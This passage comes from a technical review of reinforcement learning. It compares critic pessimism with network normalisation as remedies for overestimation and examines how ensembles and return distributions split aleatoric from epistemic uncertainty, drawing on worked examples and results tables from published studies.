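Each family offers four choices, counting "none", which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 designs. Each design was trained on seven tasks from DeepMind Control, where most tasks involve making a simulated body move, and seven from MetaWorld, where a robot arm handles objects. With 10 random seeds and two training intensities (2 or 16 updates per step of experience), this comes to nearly 18,000 runs.

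The network methods were applied only to the critic. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales a layer's outputs, for each input, to mean 0 and variance 1. Spectral normalisation divides a layer's weights by their spectral norm. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, which makes it the closest of the three to a weight-norm penalty in the training loss.

Nauman and colleagues measured overestimation as the gap between the critic's output and the average return from five rollouts of the current policy. Layer and spectral normalisation reduced overestimation more than the three methods designed to reduce it. Adding critic pessimism to agents that already had a network or plasticity method generally made them perform worse. Taking the minimum of two critics hurt performance on a hopping task, and neither resets nor layer normalisation made up for the loss. It also hurt performance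 on a task with a four-legged runner, but there the other methods compensated.

The pattern had exceptions. TOP did well on DeepMind Control, and the paper concludes that taking the minimum across critics helps with locomotion there but seriously harms performance on MetaWorld. On the two hardest tasks, which involve a simulated dog, the choice of critic pessimism made little difference once the agent had layer normalisation and resets.

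Unlike the other network methods, weight decay did poorly when it was the only addition to SAC, but combining it with resets worked better than either alone. The results therefore support normalising the critic much more than penalising its weights. They also may not extend to agents that learn from images. In a small follow-up with three seeds, layer normalisation raised the average score on a hopping task from 75 to 116, but lowered it from 173 to 88 on a task with a swinging double pendulum.

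### Two corrections for one error

These results do not establish that the network methods and the ensemble measure the same uncertainty, because two corrections can perform worse together than alone even if they measure different things. Suppose a critic overestimates by 3, and that normalisation would remove 2.5 of this and taking the minimum would subtract 2. Either correction alone would leave the critic 0.5 or 1 too high, but both together would leave it 1.5 too low.

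Layer normalisation can have this effect without measuring uncertainty. If the last hidden layer has 256 units, its normalised outputs form a vector of length at most √256 = 16 (before any learned rescaling). The critic's output, apart from the bias, then cannot exceed 16 times the norm of the final weights, however unfamiliar the action. This limits how far the critic can extrapolate, so the actor has less overestimation to exploit.

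Nauman, Ostaszewski and Cygan (2024), in *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic*, work out when ensemble pessimism stops helping. Subtracting βσ can bring the critics' mean closer to the truth if the mean is too high, but makes it worse if the mean is already too low. They show that a pessimistic critic can reach the correct values only if βσ falls to zero everywhere. In their experiments on the same two benchmarks, the critics' disagreement never fully disappeared, and even a small remainder matters because the agent subtracts it again at every step. They therefore keep some experience out of training and use it to adjust β. On 20 tasks, this gave more accurate values and better performance than the other ways of setting pessimism that they tried.

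The benchmarks limit what the 64-design test can show about aleatoric uncertainty. Both run on the physics simulator MuJoCo, and *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that MuJoCo's robot tasks are deterministic. Apart from random starting positions and the agent's own random actions, there is almost no noise for a penalty to account for. The test is good evidence that normalisation can replace ensemble pessimism as a remedy for overestimation, but it can't show whether a weight-based penalty accounts for noise in the environment, as Zhang and Zheng claim.

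### Agents that drop the minimum

*Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2024) introduced an agent called BRO, whose critic has about 5 million parameters, roughly seven times the usual number for SAC. BRO uses layer normalisation, weight decay and resets, and computes its targets from the mean of its critics. On 40 tasks it outperformed the leading methods of the time. Going back from the mean to the minimum was one of the three most damaging changes tested, along with shrinking the critic and doing fewer updates per step.

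They also tried other critic architectures inside the same agent on the dog tasks, still without the minimum:

| Critic | Average value estimate | Average gap to the target | Final return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BRO's, with layer normalisation | 58 | 0.38 | 764 |
| With spectral normalisation | 154 | 43,100 | 74 |
| Plain network | 120,000 | 60,300,000 | 167 |

Without normalisation or pessimism, the value estimates exploded. Spectral normalisation kept them moderate, but the critic fitted its targets badly and the agent performed worst of the three. Keeping a critic's values small is therefore not enough to make them accurate.

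BRO still uses disagreement between its critics, but as a bonus for epistemic uncertainty rather than a penalty. A second actor explores by favouring actions for which the value estimate plus this bonus is high. Removing that actor reduced performance by about 10 per cent, but the bonus no longer helped when the critic had 26 million parameters.

*Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro, 2025) reports results that are harder to explain if one penalty can substitute for the other. The researchers cut SAC's actor to as little as 1 per cent of its original weights, which made it collect poorer data and left the critics' values too low. Replacing the minimum of the two critics with their mean, or even their maximum, restored much of the lost performance. On a hopping task, the small actor then did better than a full-size actor trained with the minimum. They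 also tried five ways of regularising the critics, including weight decay. Many of these raised the value estimates, but they did little for performance.

Regularising a critic during training can raise its values, as with ridge regression, so these experiments are poor evidence about agents that subtract a norm from the target.

Recent work still uses the minimum. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) trains two critics that each predict a distribution of returns, and builds its targets from the one with the lower mean. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches the minimum on the grounds that underestimation usually just slows learning, while overestimation can drive the actor towards actions that only appear valuable. The experiments with small actors show that slow learning can also be a serious problem.

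*Gauging, Measuring, and Controlling Critic Complexity in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises a measure of the critic's complexity. In TD3, an agent that takes the minimum of two critics, this reliably lowered the measure but did not consistently raise returns on two walking robots. The main experiments used only two seeds. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) adds disagreement between two critics to the training loss, and acknowledges the concern that this could make them identical. If the agent also subtracted the critics' spread as a penalty, that penalty would shrink during training whether or not the agent had learned more about its environment.

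### Predicted noise as a sign of ignorance

Some offline agents learn a model of the environment and train on experience that the model generates. The actor can then exploit the model's mistakes, so these agents need a penalty where the model is unreliable. MOPO, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, subtracts it from the reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Ideally, u would be the distance between the true and learned transition probabilities. As *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains, the agent can't compute this because it doesn't know the true probabilities, so it needs an estimated upper bound. MOPO trains several models that each predict an average next state and a noise level, and uses the largest predicted noise as u.

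MOPO uses an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty to guard against epistemic uncertainty, so it can penalize the wrong transitions. Suppose one transition leads to 0 or 20 with equal probability, and two models have both learned this perfectly. Each predicts noise with a standard deviation of 10. Another transition always leads to 10, but the agent has no data on it. One model predicts 0 and the other predicts 20, each with a noise level of 1. MOPO's penalty would be ten times larger for the first transition, even though the models have learned it perfectly. In a deterministic environment, there is no real noise to predict, so a high predicted noise level is more likely to be a sign of poor fit.

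*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares several such penalties with the model's true error. On a simulated hopping robot, the ensemble's variance followed the true error most closely. The paper also reports that uncertainty estimates correlated better with the model's error than with distance from the training data.

For models that predict noise, the standard ensemble variance is the total variance, including the noise. In the example above, it is 100 for the transition the agent has learned and 101 for the one it hasn't. The good match on the robot therefore doesn't mean that this variance would track model error in a noisy environment.

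### One charge for both kinds of uncertainty

*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) deliberately merges the two kinds of uncertainty. Its offline agent, 1R2R, trains an ensemble of models. To simulate a step, it draws a set of possible next states from the whole ensemble, so the states vary with both the noise each model predicts and the disagreement between models. A risk measure then gives more weight to the next states with low values. With conditional value at risk at level 0.1, for example, only the worst tenth count. The agent samples the next state using these weights and trains SAC on the simulated and recorded data.

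They derive the size of the penalty for a simple case. Let the next state be a single number, let both its noise and the models' predicted means follow normal distributions, and let the value rise by 1 for each unit of the state. The risk measure at level 0.1 then subtracts about

1.75 √(σ_A² + σ_E²),

where σ_A is the standard deviation of the noise and σ_E that of the predicted means. Adding the variances before taking the root avoids the overcount that comes from adding standard deviations.

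With the merged penalty, the amount added for missing data depends on how noisy the transition is. When σ_A is zero, a disagreement of 4 adds 7.0 to the penalty. When σ_A is 3, the same disagreement adds only 3.5. This is reasonable if the user cares about the spread of outcomes, but not if the penalty is meant to guard against a wrong estimate of the average. The merged penalty is also still repeated over time, because 1R2R applies the risk measure at every simulated step.

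Rigter and colleagues tested 1R2R on two noisy tasks: converting currency at a random exchange rate before a deadline, and choosing drug doses for simulated HIV patients. They tuned the agents for average return over the worst 10 per cent of episodes. The table includes two cut-down versions of 1R2R, MOPO and CODAC. CODAC treats the two uncertainties separately. It learns a distribution of returns to avoid risk, and it lowers the values of unfamiliar actions.

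| Agent | Currency, worst 10% | Currency, all | HIV, worst 10% | HIV, all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R with a single model | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| MOPO | 55.0 | 64.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the currency task, removing the ensemble hardly changed the scores, so aversion to noise accounted for almost all of the effect. The ensemble mattered more on deterministic robots, where training without it became unstable on some datasets. The HIV results for the cut-down versions are less certain because their scores varied widely between the five training runs. MOPO's currency score resembles that of a risk-averse agent, as expected from a penalty on predicted noise, but it also varied widely.

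The comparison between 1R2R and CODAC comes closest to testing one merged penalty against two separate ones. The agents performed about the same on the currency task, but 1R2R did far better on the HIV task. When Rigter and colleagues added random pushes to two simulated robots, 1R2R had the better worst-case score on 9 of 12 datasets, and the three where it did worse all used the stronger pushes. However, unlike 1R2R, CODAC doesn't learn a model of the environment, so the difference may have nothing to do with merging the penalties. A cleaner test would compare 1R2R with a version of the same agent that uses separate penalties.

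These experiments also show that agents with similar scores on a deterministic benchmark can differ widely in their worst episodes once randomness is added. On one set of deterministic recordings from the hopping robot, IQL averaged 94.7 and 1R2R averaged 92.9. With moderate random pushes and a comparable dataset, the worst 10 per cent of episodes averaged −0.6 for IQL and 43.9 for 1R2R. Part of the drop comes from averaging only the worst episodes instead of all of them.

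An agent that merges the penalties can't treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. A currency trader might accept ordinary fluctuations in the exchange rate but refuse trades for which there is no data. In 1R2R, a stronger aversion to unfamiliar trades also means a stronger aversion to volatile ones. In the currency task, risk aversion lowered the overall average from 99.7 to 78.8, so a trader who cared only about the average would not want it. Rigter and colleagues leave separate weights for the two uncertainties to future work.

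### Pessimism based on noise alone

Özalp's Stochastic Actor-Critic bases its pessimism only on the one-step spread, which he classes as aleatoric. For comparison, he built a version that instead takes the minimum of two critics of the same kind. The original scored higher on eight of nine tasks. But the comparison favours the original, because he chose its pessimism coefficient β and whether it used dropout by what scored best on each task.

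His scores at different levels of β are more informative:

| Task | β = 0 | β = 0.125 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.375 | β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopping robot, deterministic | 1,132 | 1,309 | 2,643 | 3,318 | 3,364 |
| Moon lander, strong wind | 266 | 264 | 157 | 14 | −78 |

Pessimism helped most on the deterministic robot, where the spread can't come from the environment. On the windy lander, the best setting was no pessimism, and its score is the one counted as beating the minimum. Özalp suggests that the spread comes mostly from errors in the critic in simpler tasks, but more from the environment in harder ones, where penalising it discourages exploration. If so, his penalty reduces overestimation to the extent that it measures something other than noise.

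The penalty can still produce real aversion to risk. In a navigation task with a zone where the agent sometimes incurs a large loss, agents with a higher β went around the zone, while those with a lower β went through it. This experiment was an illustration, with one agent trained for each value of β.

An agent can also use an ensemble's spread to penalise noise. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* tests this in a simulation of superconducting wire production with rewards that are noisy by design. One version of its agent penalises disagreement among ten copies of the value estimates, each trained on a random half of the experience. Another penalises how much a single set of estimates fluctuates during training. The paper reports that the ensemble version reduced the standard deviation of returns by 44 per cent, while the fluctuation version reduced it by 63 per cent. It attributes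 the difference to the ensemble measuring epistemic uncertainty in a task dominated by noise.

Those percentages exaggerate the difference. Both agents ended up with a standard deviation of about 2.5, but without the penalties they had started at 4.48 for the ensemble version and 6.78 for the fluctuation version. The ensemble version also needed a coefficient ten times larger, but this is weak evidence of a difference because the two coefficients multiply different quantities. The results at a smaller coefficient are better evidence. There the ensemble penalty raised the standard deviation from 4.48 to 5.55, whereas the fluctuation penalty lowered it at every coefficient tested.

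## Splitting uncertainty with ensembles of return distributions

In distributional reinforcement learning, an agent learns the whole distribution of returns for each action, so it can estimate noise from the distribution's spread rather than from fluctuations in its value estimates. If several networks each learn a return distribution, the spread within the distributions estimates noise, and the differences between them estimate epistemic uncertainty. This separates the two much more directly than comparing a weight norm with the spread of ordinary critics. However, researchers use several formulas for the split, which can disagree, and the usual way of computing targets can make epistemic uncertainty look like noise.

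### Learning quantiles

A distributional critic learns from a version of the Bellman equation in which both sides are random quantities with the same distribution:

Z(s, a) = r + γZ(s′, a′).

Many agents represent Z by its quantiles. The quantile at level τ is the number that a fraction τ of returns fall below. The network has one output q for each level, and for each observed return z it minimises the loss

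ρ(z − q) = (z − q)(τ − 1[z < q]),

where 1[z < q] is 1 if the return is below the output and 0 otherwise. For τ = 0.25, each return above q pulls it up with a force of 0.25, and each return below pushes it down with a force of 0.75. If returns are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the forces balance at 25, because three quarters of the returns are above that point. For the coin action, the outputs at levels 0.25 and 0.75 settle at 0 and 20, and their variance is 100, which is the correct noise variance.

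Another popular representation, the categorical one, learns a probability for each return on a fixed list. This can add variance that the true return doesn't have. If the list contains 10 and 20 but nothing in between, a return that is always 15 is represented as 10 or 20 with equal probability, which has a variance of 25.

The choice of representation matters even more in unfamiliar states. In *Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Zanger, Böhmer and Spaan (2023) removed all rewards from a grid task and had agents choose actions by a single statistic of the predicted return, such as its variance. The agents' coverage of the grid depended strongly on whether they represented the return distribution with quantiles or categories. So in states with little data, the spread of a learned return distribution partly reflects how the network encodes distributions.

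A return distribution also depends on the policy being followed. Suppose an action leads to a choice between the coin and a sure 9. A risk-neutral agent will take the coin, so it learns a wide return distribution for the earlier action. An agent that dislikes risk will take the 9 and face no noise. If it uses the risk-neutral agent's distribution, it penalises the earlier action for a gamble it will never take. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, make this argument against training an agent to be risk-neutral and adding risk aversion afterwards.

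### Why a return distribution is no substitute for a posterior

Even a perfectly learned return distribution, such as the coin action's two spikes, contains no information about how uncertain the agent is about values, though the name *distributional* can suggest that it does. This is why Thompson sampling from return distributions failed in the earlier choice between a coin and a better sure payment, an example that comes from Lemma 5 of *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

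Quantiles can represent a distribution over returns or over values. Luis and colleagues use quantile regression to learn a posterior over values. If the next state is worth 0 or 20, and the agent's posterior allows a probability of either 0.4 or 0.6 for the 20, the return distribution has spikes at 0 and 20, while the value distribution has spikes at 8 and 12, the averages under the two probabilities.

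### The Clements decomposition

To get both estimates from one set of networks, Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat each network as a sample from a posterior over weights θ. If yᵢ(θ) is a network's output for quantile i, their definitions are

epistemic = meanᵢ[Var_θ(yᵢ)]

aleatoric = Varᵢ[mean_θ(yᵢ)].

The epistemic term is the variance across networks at each quantile, averaged over quantiles. The aleatoric term is the variance across quantiles of the networks' average prediction at each quantile. The two terms add up to the variance of all the pooled outputs.

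Clements and colleagues prove that the variance of a single network's quantiles, a simpler measure of noise, is on average larger than their aleatoric term whenever the networks disagree about the shape of the distribution. Errors push a network's quantiles apart, which looks like noise. Averaging each quantile over the networks cancels some of these errors. Suppose a return is always 10, but the networks have seen no data, and each of their 50 quantiles is 10 plus an independent error with a variance of 25. One network's quantiles then have a variance of about 24.5. Averaged over many networks, each quantile is close to 10, so the aleatoric term is close to its correct value of zero.

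Averaging doesn't always remove the whole error. After one try of the steady action, the agent gave weights of ½, ¼ and ¼ to three models, in which the return is always 10, either 0 or 10, and either 10 or 20. Their lower and upper quantiles are (10, 10), (0, 10) and (10, 20). A single network drawn with these weights has an average quantile variance of 12.5. The averaged prediction is (7.5, 12.5), so the Clements formulas give an aleatoric term of 6.25 and an epistemic term of 18.75. This is closer to the truth than 12.5 for each, but the aleatoric term should be 0 because the action has no noise.

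Training many networks takes a lot of compute, so Clements and colleagues use two, A and B. They estimate the epistemic term as half the average squared difference between the networks' quantiles, and the aleatoric term as the covariance of the two sets of quantiles. Errors that are independent between the networks don't raise the covariance on average. Both variance estimates are unbiased if the networks are independent samples from the posterior.

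An estimator can be right on average while its single estimates vary widely. The paper proves that this variation shrinks as the number of quantiles grows, but only if errors in different quantiles are uncorrelated. In its experiments, networks with 10 units per layer showed strong correlations and gave poor uncertainty estimates, while networks with 100 did much better. The assumption also suits value estimates poorly. With 50 independent errors of variance 25, the mean of the quantiles has a variance of only 0.5, so the agent's value estimate is already fairly accurate. If the whole distribution might instead be too high or too low, all the errors move together and extra quantiles don't help. For normally distributed errors, two networks would then give less than 1 per cent of the correct epistemic variance about 8 per cent of the time.

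Clements and colleagues tested the correction on a small grid beside a cliff. Walking along the ledge gives an average return of 4.8, but each step there has a 5 per cent chance that the wind knocks the agent off. A longer, safe route always gives 4. Two risk-averse agents subtracted half the estimated standard deviation of the noise from each value. Over 30 runs, both learned to take the safe route, but the agent that used a single network's quantile variance took longer and fell more often than the one that used the covariance. This is consistent with the argument that the variance of a single network's quantiles includes epistemic uncertainty.

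The same problem affects agents that take their two estimates from different methods. *Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) measures noise by the spread of a learned return distribution and ignorance with a separate ensemble of ordinary critics. Clements and colleagues object that the spread also includes ignorance in unfamiliar states. An agent that subtracted both estimates as penalties would count ignorance twice in those states.

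### Two standard formulas that disagree

The law of total variance splits an ensemble's variance differently, into the average variance within members (aleatoric) and the variance of the members' means (epistemic). Charpentier and colleagues split their ensemble's variance this way. Hoel and colleagues take the aleatoric term from Clements and the epistemic term from the law of total variance.

Suppose an ensemble has two members, each of which predicts two quantiles:

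| Members' quantiles | Formula | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 10) and (4, 6) | Clements | 9 | 4 |
| | Law of total variance | 13 | 0 |
| | Hoel | 9 | 0 |
| (0, 10) and (4, 14) | All three | 25 | 4 |

With (0, 10) and (4, 14), the members predict distributions of the same shape at different positions, and the formulas give the same results. With (0, 10) and (4, 6), both members predict a mean of 5, but one distribution is much wider. Clements counts disagreement about the width as ignorance, because more data would settle it, and so assigns 4 to ignorance. The law of total variance counts only disagreement about the mean as ignorance, so it assigns that 4 to noise. Hoel's pairing leaves out the 4, so its terms add up to 9 instead of 13.

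The law of total variance gives the right epistemic term for a penalty that guards against errors in the value, because the value is the mean return and every member's mean is 5. The Clements term is more useful for an agent meant to avoid bad outcomes, because the ensemble leaves it uncertain whether a bad return would be 0 or 4.

The Clements term can greatly overstate uncertainty about a value. After 1,000 flips of the coin action, the variance of the estimated mean is 0.1. But the agent is still unsure whether the probability of 0 is, say, 0.49 or 0.51, so it doesn't know if the quantile at level 0.5 is 0 or 20. Averaged over many quantiles, this uncertainty produces a Clements term of about 3.6. The term does shrink with data, as an epistemic measure should, but for payouts like these it shrinks much more slowly than the uncertainty about the mean. With 100,000 flips, the variance of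 the mean would fall by a factor of 100, to 0.001, while the Clements term would fall only by a factor of 10, to about 0.36.

### Ignorance about later states that looks like noise

So far we have assumed that the networks learn from actual returns. In practice they learn from Bellman targets, which contain other networks' predictions about the next state and any errors in them.

Take the earlier chain, in which a well-known state B leads to C (with γ = 0.9) and the agent has no data on C. Suppose one ensemble member now predicts that C always returns 5, and the other that it always returns 15. The environment is deterministic, so all of this uncertainty is ignorance. What happens at B depends on whether each member learns from its own predictions or from all the members' predictions pooled into one distribution:

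| Targets | Member 1 at B | Member 2 at B | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own | (4.5, 4.5) | (13.5, 13.5) | 0 | 20.25 |
| Pooled | (4.5, 13.5) | (4.5, 13.5) | 20.25 | 0 |

With pooled targets, both members correctly learn the distribution they are given, so both predict a noisy return for B. Under both the Clements formulas and the law of total variance, all of this variance counts as aleatoric, and neither method can trace it back to disagreement about C.

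Pooling also makes the agent count the same uncertainty exactly twice if it subtracts both penalties. At C the members disagree by a standard deviation of 5, so penalising disagreement inside the target lowers B's mean from 9 to 4.5. B's learned distribution still has a standard deviation of 4.5, so a penalty on noise lowers the value again, to 0, for a total penalty of 9 on an uncertainty of 4.5.

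Zanger and colleagues identify the underlying problem, which is that when ensemble members share targets, their disagreement measures how badly they fit the target, not how far they are from the true return distribution. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* proves a simpler version of this problem. If a network learns a mean and a variance by minimising the expected squared gap to an independent, uncertain target, the best variance is zero, however uncertain the target is. *Bayesian Bellman Operators* (2021) makes a similar criticism of methods that treat the target as a fixed label and ignore its dependence on the critic.

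Clements and colleagues acknowledge that their epistemic term covers only one step when the agent uses Bellman targets, because their two networks both learn from the targets of a third network, which chooses the actions. They argue that one-step uncertainty still identifies rarely visited actions, which is what exploration needs. It is less useful as a penalty because it leaves out epistemic uncertainty about later states.

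Some errors remain even with separate targets. Teng, van de Panne and Wood (2022) point out in *Exploration with Multi-Sample Target Values for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that early targets often rely on actions the agent has hardly tried. Errors in the estimates for those actions spread back through the targets and probably widen the learned return distributions, especially at the start of training. A single member's estimate of noise can therefore include epistemic uncertainty. If the members make different errors, averaging their quantiles will cancel part of the extra width, but errors they share will stay in the aleatoric term.

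This may explain why return distributions sometimes help with exploration despite Lemma 5. Teng and colleagues cite earlier work in which exploration based on the spread of returns did best on four of five difficult tasks. Their own agent adds a bonus for that spread and also averages its targets over several next actions. After 200,000 steps on a simulated humanoid, it scored 2,218 and an ordinary quantile agent scored 1,154, but on a four-legged robot it scored 1,088 and the quantile agent scored 1,558. These results are weak evidence that the bonus helps, because there were five runs per task and the standard deviation on the humanoid was about 1,400.

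Another remedy is to add up the one-step disagreements along the agent's path. Zanger and colleagues prove that the distance from the ensemble's long-run prediction is at most the one-step error plus a discounted multiple of the expected distance at the next state. Their agent learns this sum as if it were a value function and uses it as an exploration bonus. The theorem adds distances, which accumulate like standard deviations, so the bound can be much too large over long paths.

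They tested the agent on grids of up to 100 by 100 where only one sequence of moves earns the reward. With four distributional networks, it had roughly half the median number of unrewarded episodes of other agents, some of which used 20 or more networks. A version that trained the members separately and used their raw disagreement did much worse. This is somewhat surprising, because separate targets should carry disagreement back from state to state on their own. The result suggests that separate targets alone don't guarantee a useful signal, at least in small ensembles.

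*Some Supervision Required* (2022) also adds up one-step uncertainties, but it confuses the two kinds in the opposite direction. It learns the uncertainties from single observed transitions and notes that this inflates the estimates of epistemic uncertainty. The inflation comes from noise. For the coin action, even a critic with the correct value of 10 is off by 10 on every payout.

### Four requirements and four methods

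Charpentier and colleagues proposed four requirements for uncertainty estimates in reinforcement learning:

- Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the agent trains for longer in one environment.
- An agent that explores by sampling from its epistemic distribution should learn faster than one that samples from its aleatoric distribution.
- Epistemic uncertainty should be higher in environments very different from the training environment.
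- Sampling from the epistemic distribution should also give better results in altered environments.

They added four methods to DQN and ran each one five times on three small control tasks: balancing a pole, swinging up a two-part arm and landing a spacecraft. For the test of unfamiliar environments, they replaced the state with random numbers. The methods were dropout, an ensemble, deep kernel learning (a network whose outputs feed a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain away from its data) and an evidential network, which estimates how common states like the current one were in training. Their overall verdicts were:

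| Requirement | Dropout | Ensemble | Deep kernel | Evidential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls with training | No | No | No | Yes |
| Faster learning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Detects unfamiliar states | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Better in altered environments | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Deep kernel learning fails two of the requirements because it gives only one combined estimate, so there is no separate aleatoric distribution to compare.

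The ensemble's failure on the first requirement matters most for an epistemic penalty. Its disagreement should have fallen as data accumulated, but it rose or failed to settle. Scale may explain part of the rise. A critic's outputs typically start near zero and grow as the agent learns to earn more reward, so disagreement can grow in absolute terms even if it shrinks relative to the values. A better policy also reaches new states, which can also raise disagreement. The ensemble also lacked prior functions, which are meant to make disagreement large at the start.

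An entangled estimate could still meet all four requirements, because none of them involves changing the noise in the training environment while holding the amount of data fixed. Two of the tasks, the pole and the arm, have deterministic physics in their standard versions, so their environments had almost no noise for the aleatoric estimates to measure.

### Tests with noisy environments

Hoel and colleagues come closer to showing that the two estimates carry different information. They trained a simulated truck to cross a junction where buildings hide some of the traffic and other drivers may turn or go straight. Their ensemble has ten quantile networks with prior functions, and each member learns from its own targets. If either uncertainty estimate exceeds a threshold, the truck stops before the junction if it still can. They trained each agent five times and tested it on 1,000 crossings:

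| Agent | Noise threshold | Ignorance threshold | Collisions | Crossing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | None | None | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Ensemble | None | None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Ensemble | 1.5 | None | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Ensemble | 1.0 | None | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| Ensemble | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Two changes each removed the last collisions left at a noise threshold of 1.5. Lowering that threshold to 1.0 added about 24 seconds to the average crossing, while adding a threshold for ignorance added less than 2 seconds. If the noise and ignorance estimates measured the same thing, the second threshold should not have had this advantage. However, those last collisions numbered only about three per thousand crossings.

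Another test removed the hidden areas and raised the top speed of the other cars from 15 metres per second, the maximum in training, to as much as 25. With a strict enough threshold on epistemic uncertainty, collisions didn't increase. This shows that the epistemic estimate responds to unfamiliar traffic, but showing that the aleatoric estimate stays the same would require recording both estimates as the traffic speeds up.

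*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* uses the Clements split to decide which stored transitions an agent should learn from again. Agents often replay the transitions with the largest errors relative to their Bellman targets, but a noisy transition keeps producing large errors even after the agent has learned its average. The paper therefore ranks transitions by

½ log(1 + E/A),

where A is the Clements aleatoric term and E is the epistemic term plus the squared distance between the ensemble's mean and the target. The distance is there because members can agree on a wrong value.

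Adding the distance makes E depend on noise again, because the target is itself a random sample. Even when the agent knows the coin's mean perfectly, each payout is 10 away from it, so E is about 100. Dividing by A, which is also 100, limits this effect. The priority is then ½ log 2, or about 0.35, the same as for a fully learned action with much less noise. The paper reports that ranking by E alone didn't work well in practice. It attributes this to uncertainty being harder to reduce where data are noisy, but the noise in E could be another reason.

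In a toy problem with five actions of equal average reward and increasing noise, ranking transitions by error led the agent to replay the noisiest actions too often. The new ranking did almost as well as one based on the true error in each estimate, which a real agent can't know. On 57 Atari games, with ten quantile networks and three runs per game, the agent using the new ranking had a higher median score than an otherwise identical ensemble that ranked transitions by error. These results are good evidence that the ratio is useful for choosing what to replay, but the Atari scores don't show whether either term is accurate.

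Recent applications make the epistemic term harder to interpret. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) combines several quantile critics with dropout and adds a training term that pushes the critics' mean returns apart so that they don't all converge. As with EDAC, the strength of that term partly determines how much the critics disagree. Dropout has a separate problem. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* proves that with a fixed dropout rate, the spread stays the same no matter how many times the whole dataset is duplicated.

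## Tests of the standard decompositions on real models

Researchers can test whether a decomposition separates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty only in cases where they know or control at least one of them. Most such cases come from supervised learning, chiefly image classification, so the evidence applies only indirectly to value functions.

The classifier results about how networks behave apply to critics better than the results about a particular formula. Critics are neural networks too, and designers build ensembles of them in much the same way, so if larger classifiers disagree less with one another, larger critics may too. A formula is harder to apply to critics because a classifier outputs probabilities for a fixed list of labels, while an ordinary critic outputs a single number. The tests also use labels that stay fixed throughout training, whereas Bellman targets change.

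### The entropy decomposition

For classifiers, the standard split uses entropy instead of variance. The entropy of a prediction p is

H(p) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability of label k. It is zero for a certain prediction and reaches its maximum, log C, when all C labels are equally likely. If p̄ is the average prediction of an ensemble, then

H(p̄) = E[H(p)] + I.

Total entropy equals expected entropy plus mutual information. Expected entropy is the average entropy of the ensemble members' individual predictions, and mutual information (I) measures how much the members disagree. Researchers usually interpret the first as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic uncertainty.

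Suppose the label is the payout of an action, either 0 or 20, and an ensemble of two models predicts the probability of 20. With natural logarithms, the split is:

| Probabilities of 20 | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

The total uncertainty is the same in every row because the average prediction is always 0.5. The decomposition attributes all of it to noise when both models predict 0.5, and all of it to ignorance when one model predicts 0 and the other predicts 1.

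### Objections to mutual information

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have and argue that mutual information lacks several of them. They also question whether total uncertainty should be a sum of two parts. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, list three of these violations: mutual information isn't highest under complete ignorance, doesn't always rise when beliefs spread out around the same mean, and changes when beliefs shift without spreading.

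The dispute over complete ignorance is partly about what "epistemic" means. Suppose one agent considers every probability of the 20 payout from 0 to 1 equally plausible, and another has ruled out everything except 0 and 1. The mutual information is 0.193 for the first agent and 0.693 for the second. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) uses the second case to show how far definitions diverge. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum in that case if it means disagreement between models, but close to zero if it means how many models are still possible, as in Wimmer and colleagues' axioms, because only two remain.

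Disagreement is the better basis for a penalty that guards against errors in a value. The variance of the action's value is 33 for the agent that considers every probability and 100 for the agent that considers only two. The second agent's estimate of 10 is certain to be off by 10.

The objection about spread depends on how we define a wider spread. If we widen it by replacing each member's prediction with several that average to it, total entropy stays the same and expected entropy cannot rise, so mutual information cannot fall.

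The objection about shifts matters more for values. If two models give the payout of 20 a probability of 0.6 and 0.4 for one action, and 0.2 and 0 for another, the mutual information is 0.020 for the first action and 0.075 for the second, nearly four times as much. But the models' values are 12 and 8 for the first action and 4 and 0 for the second, so their standard deviation is 2 for both. Mutual information would rank the second action as more uncertain even though the agent is equally unsure of both values.

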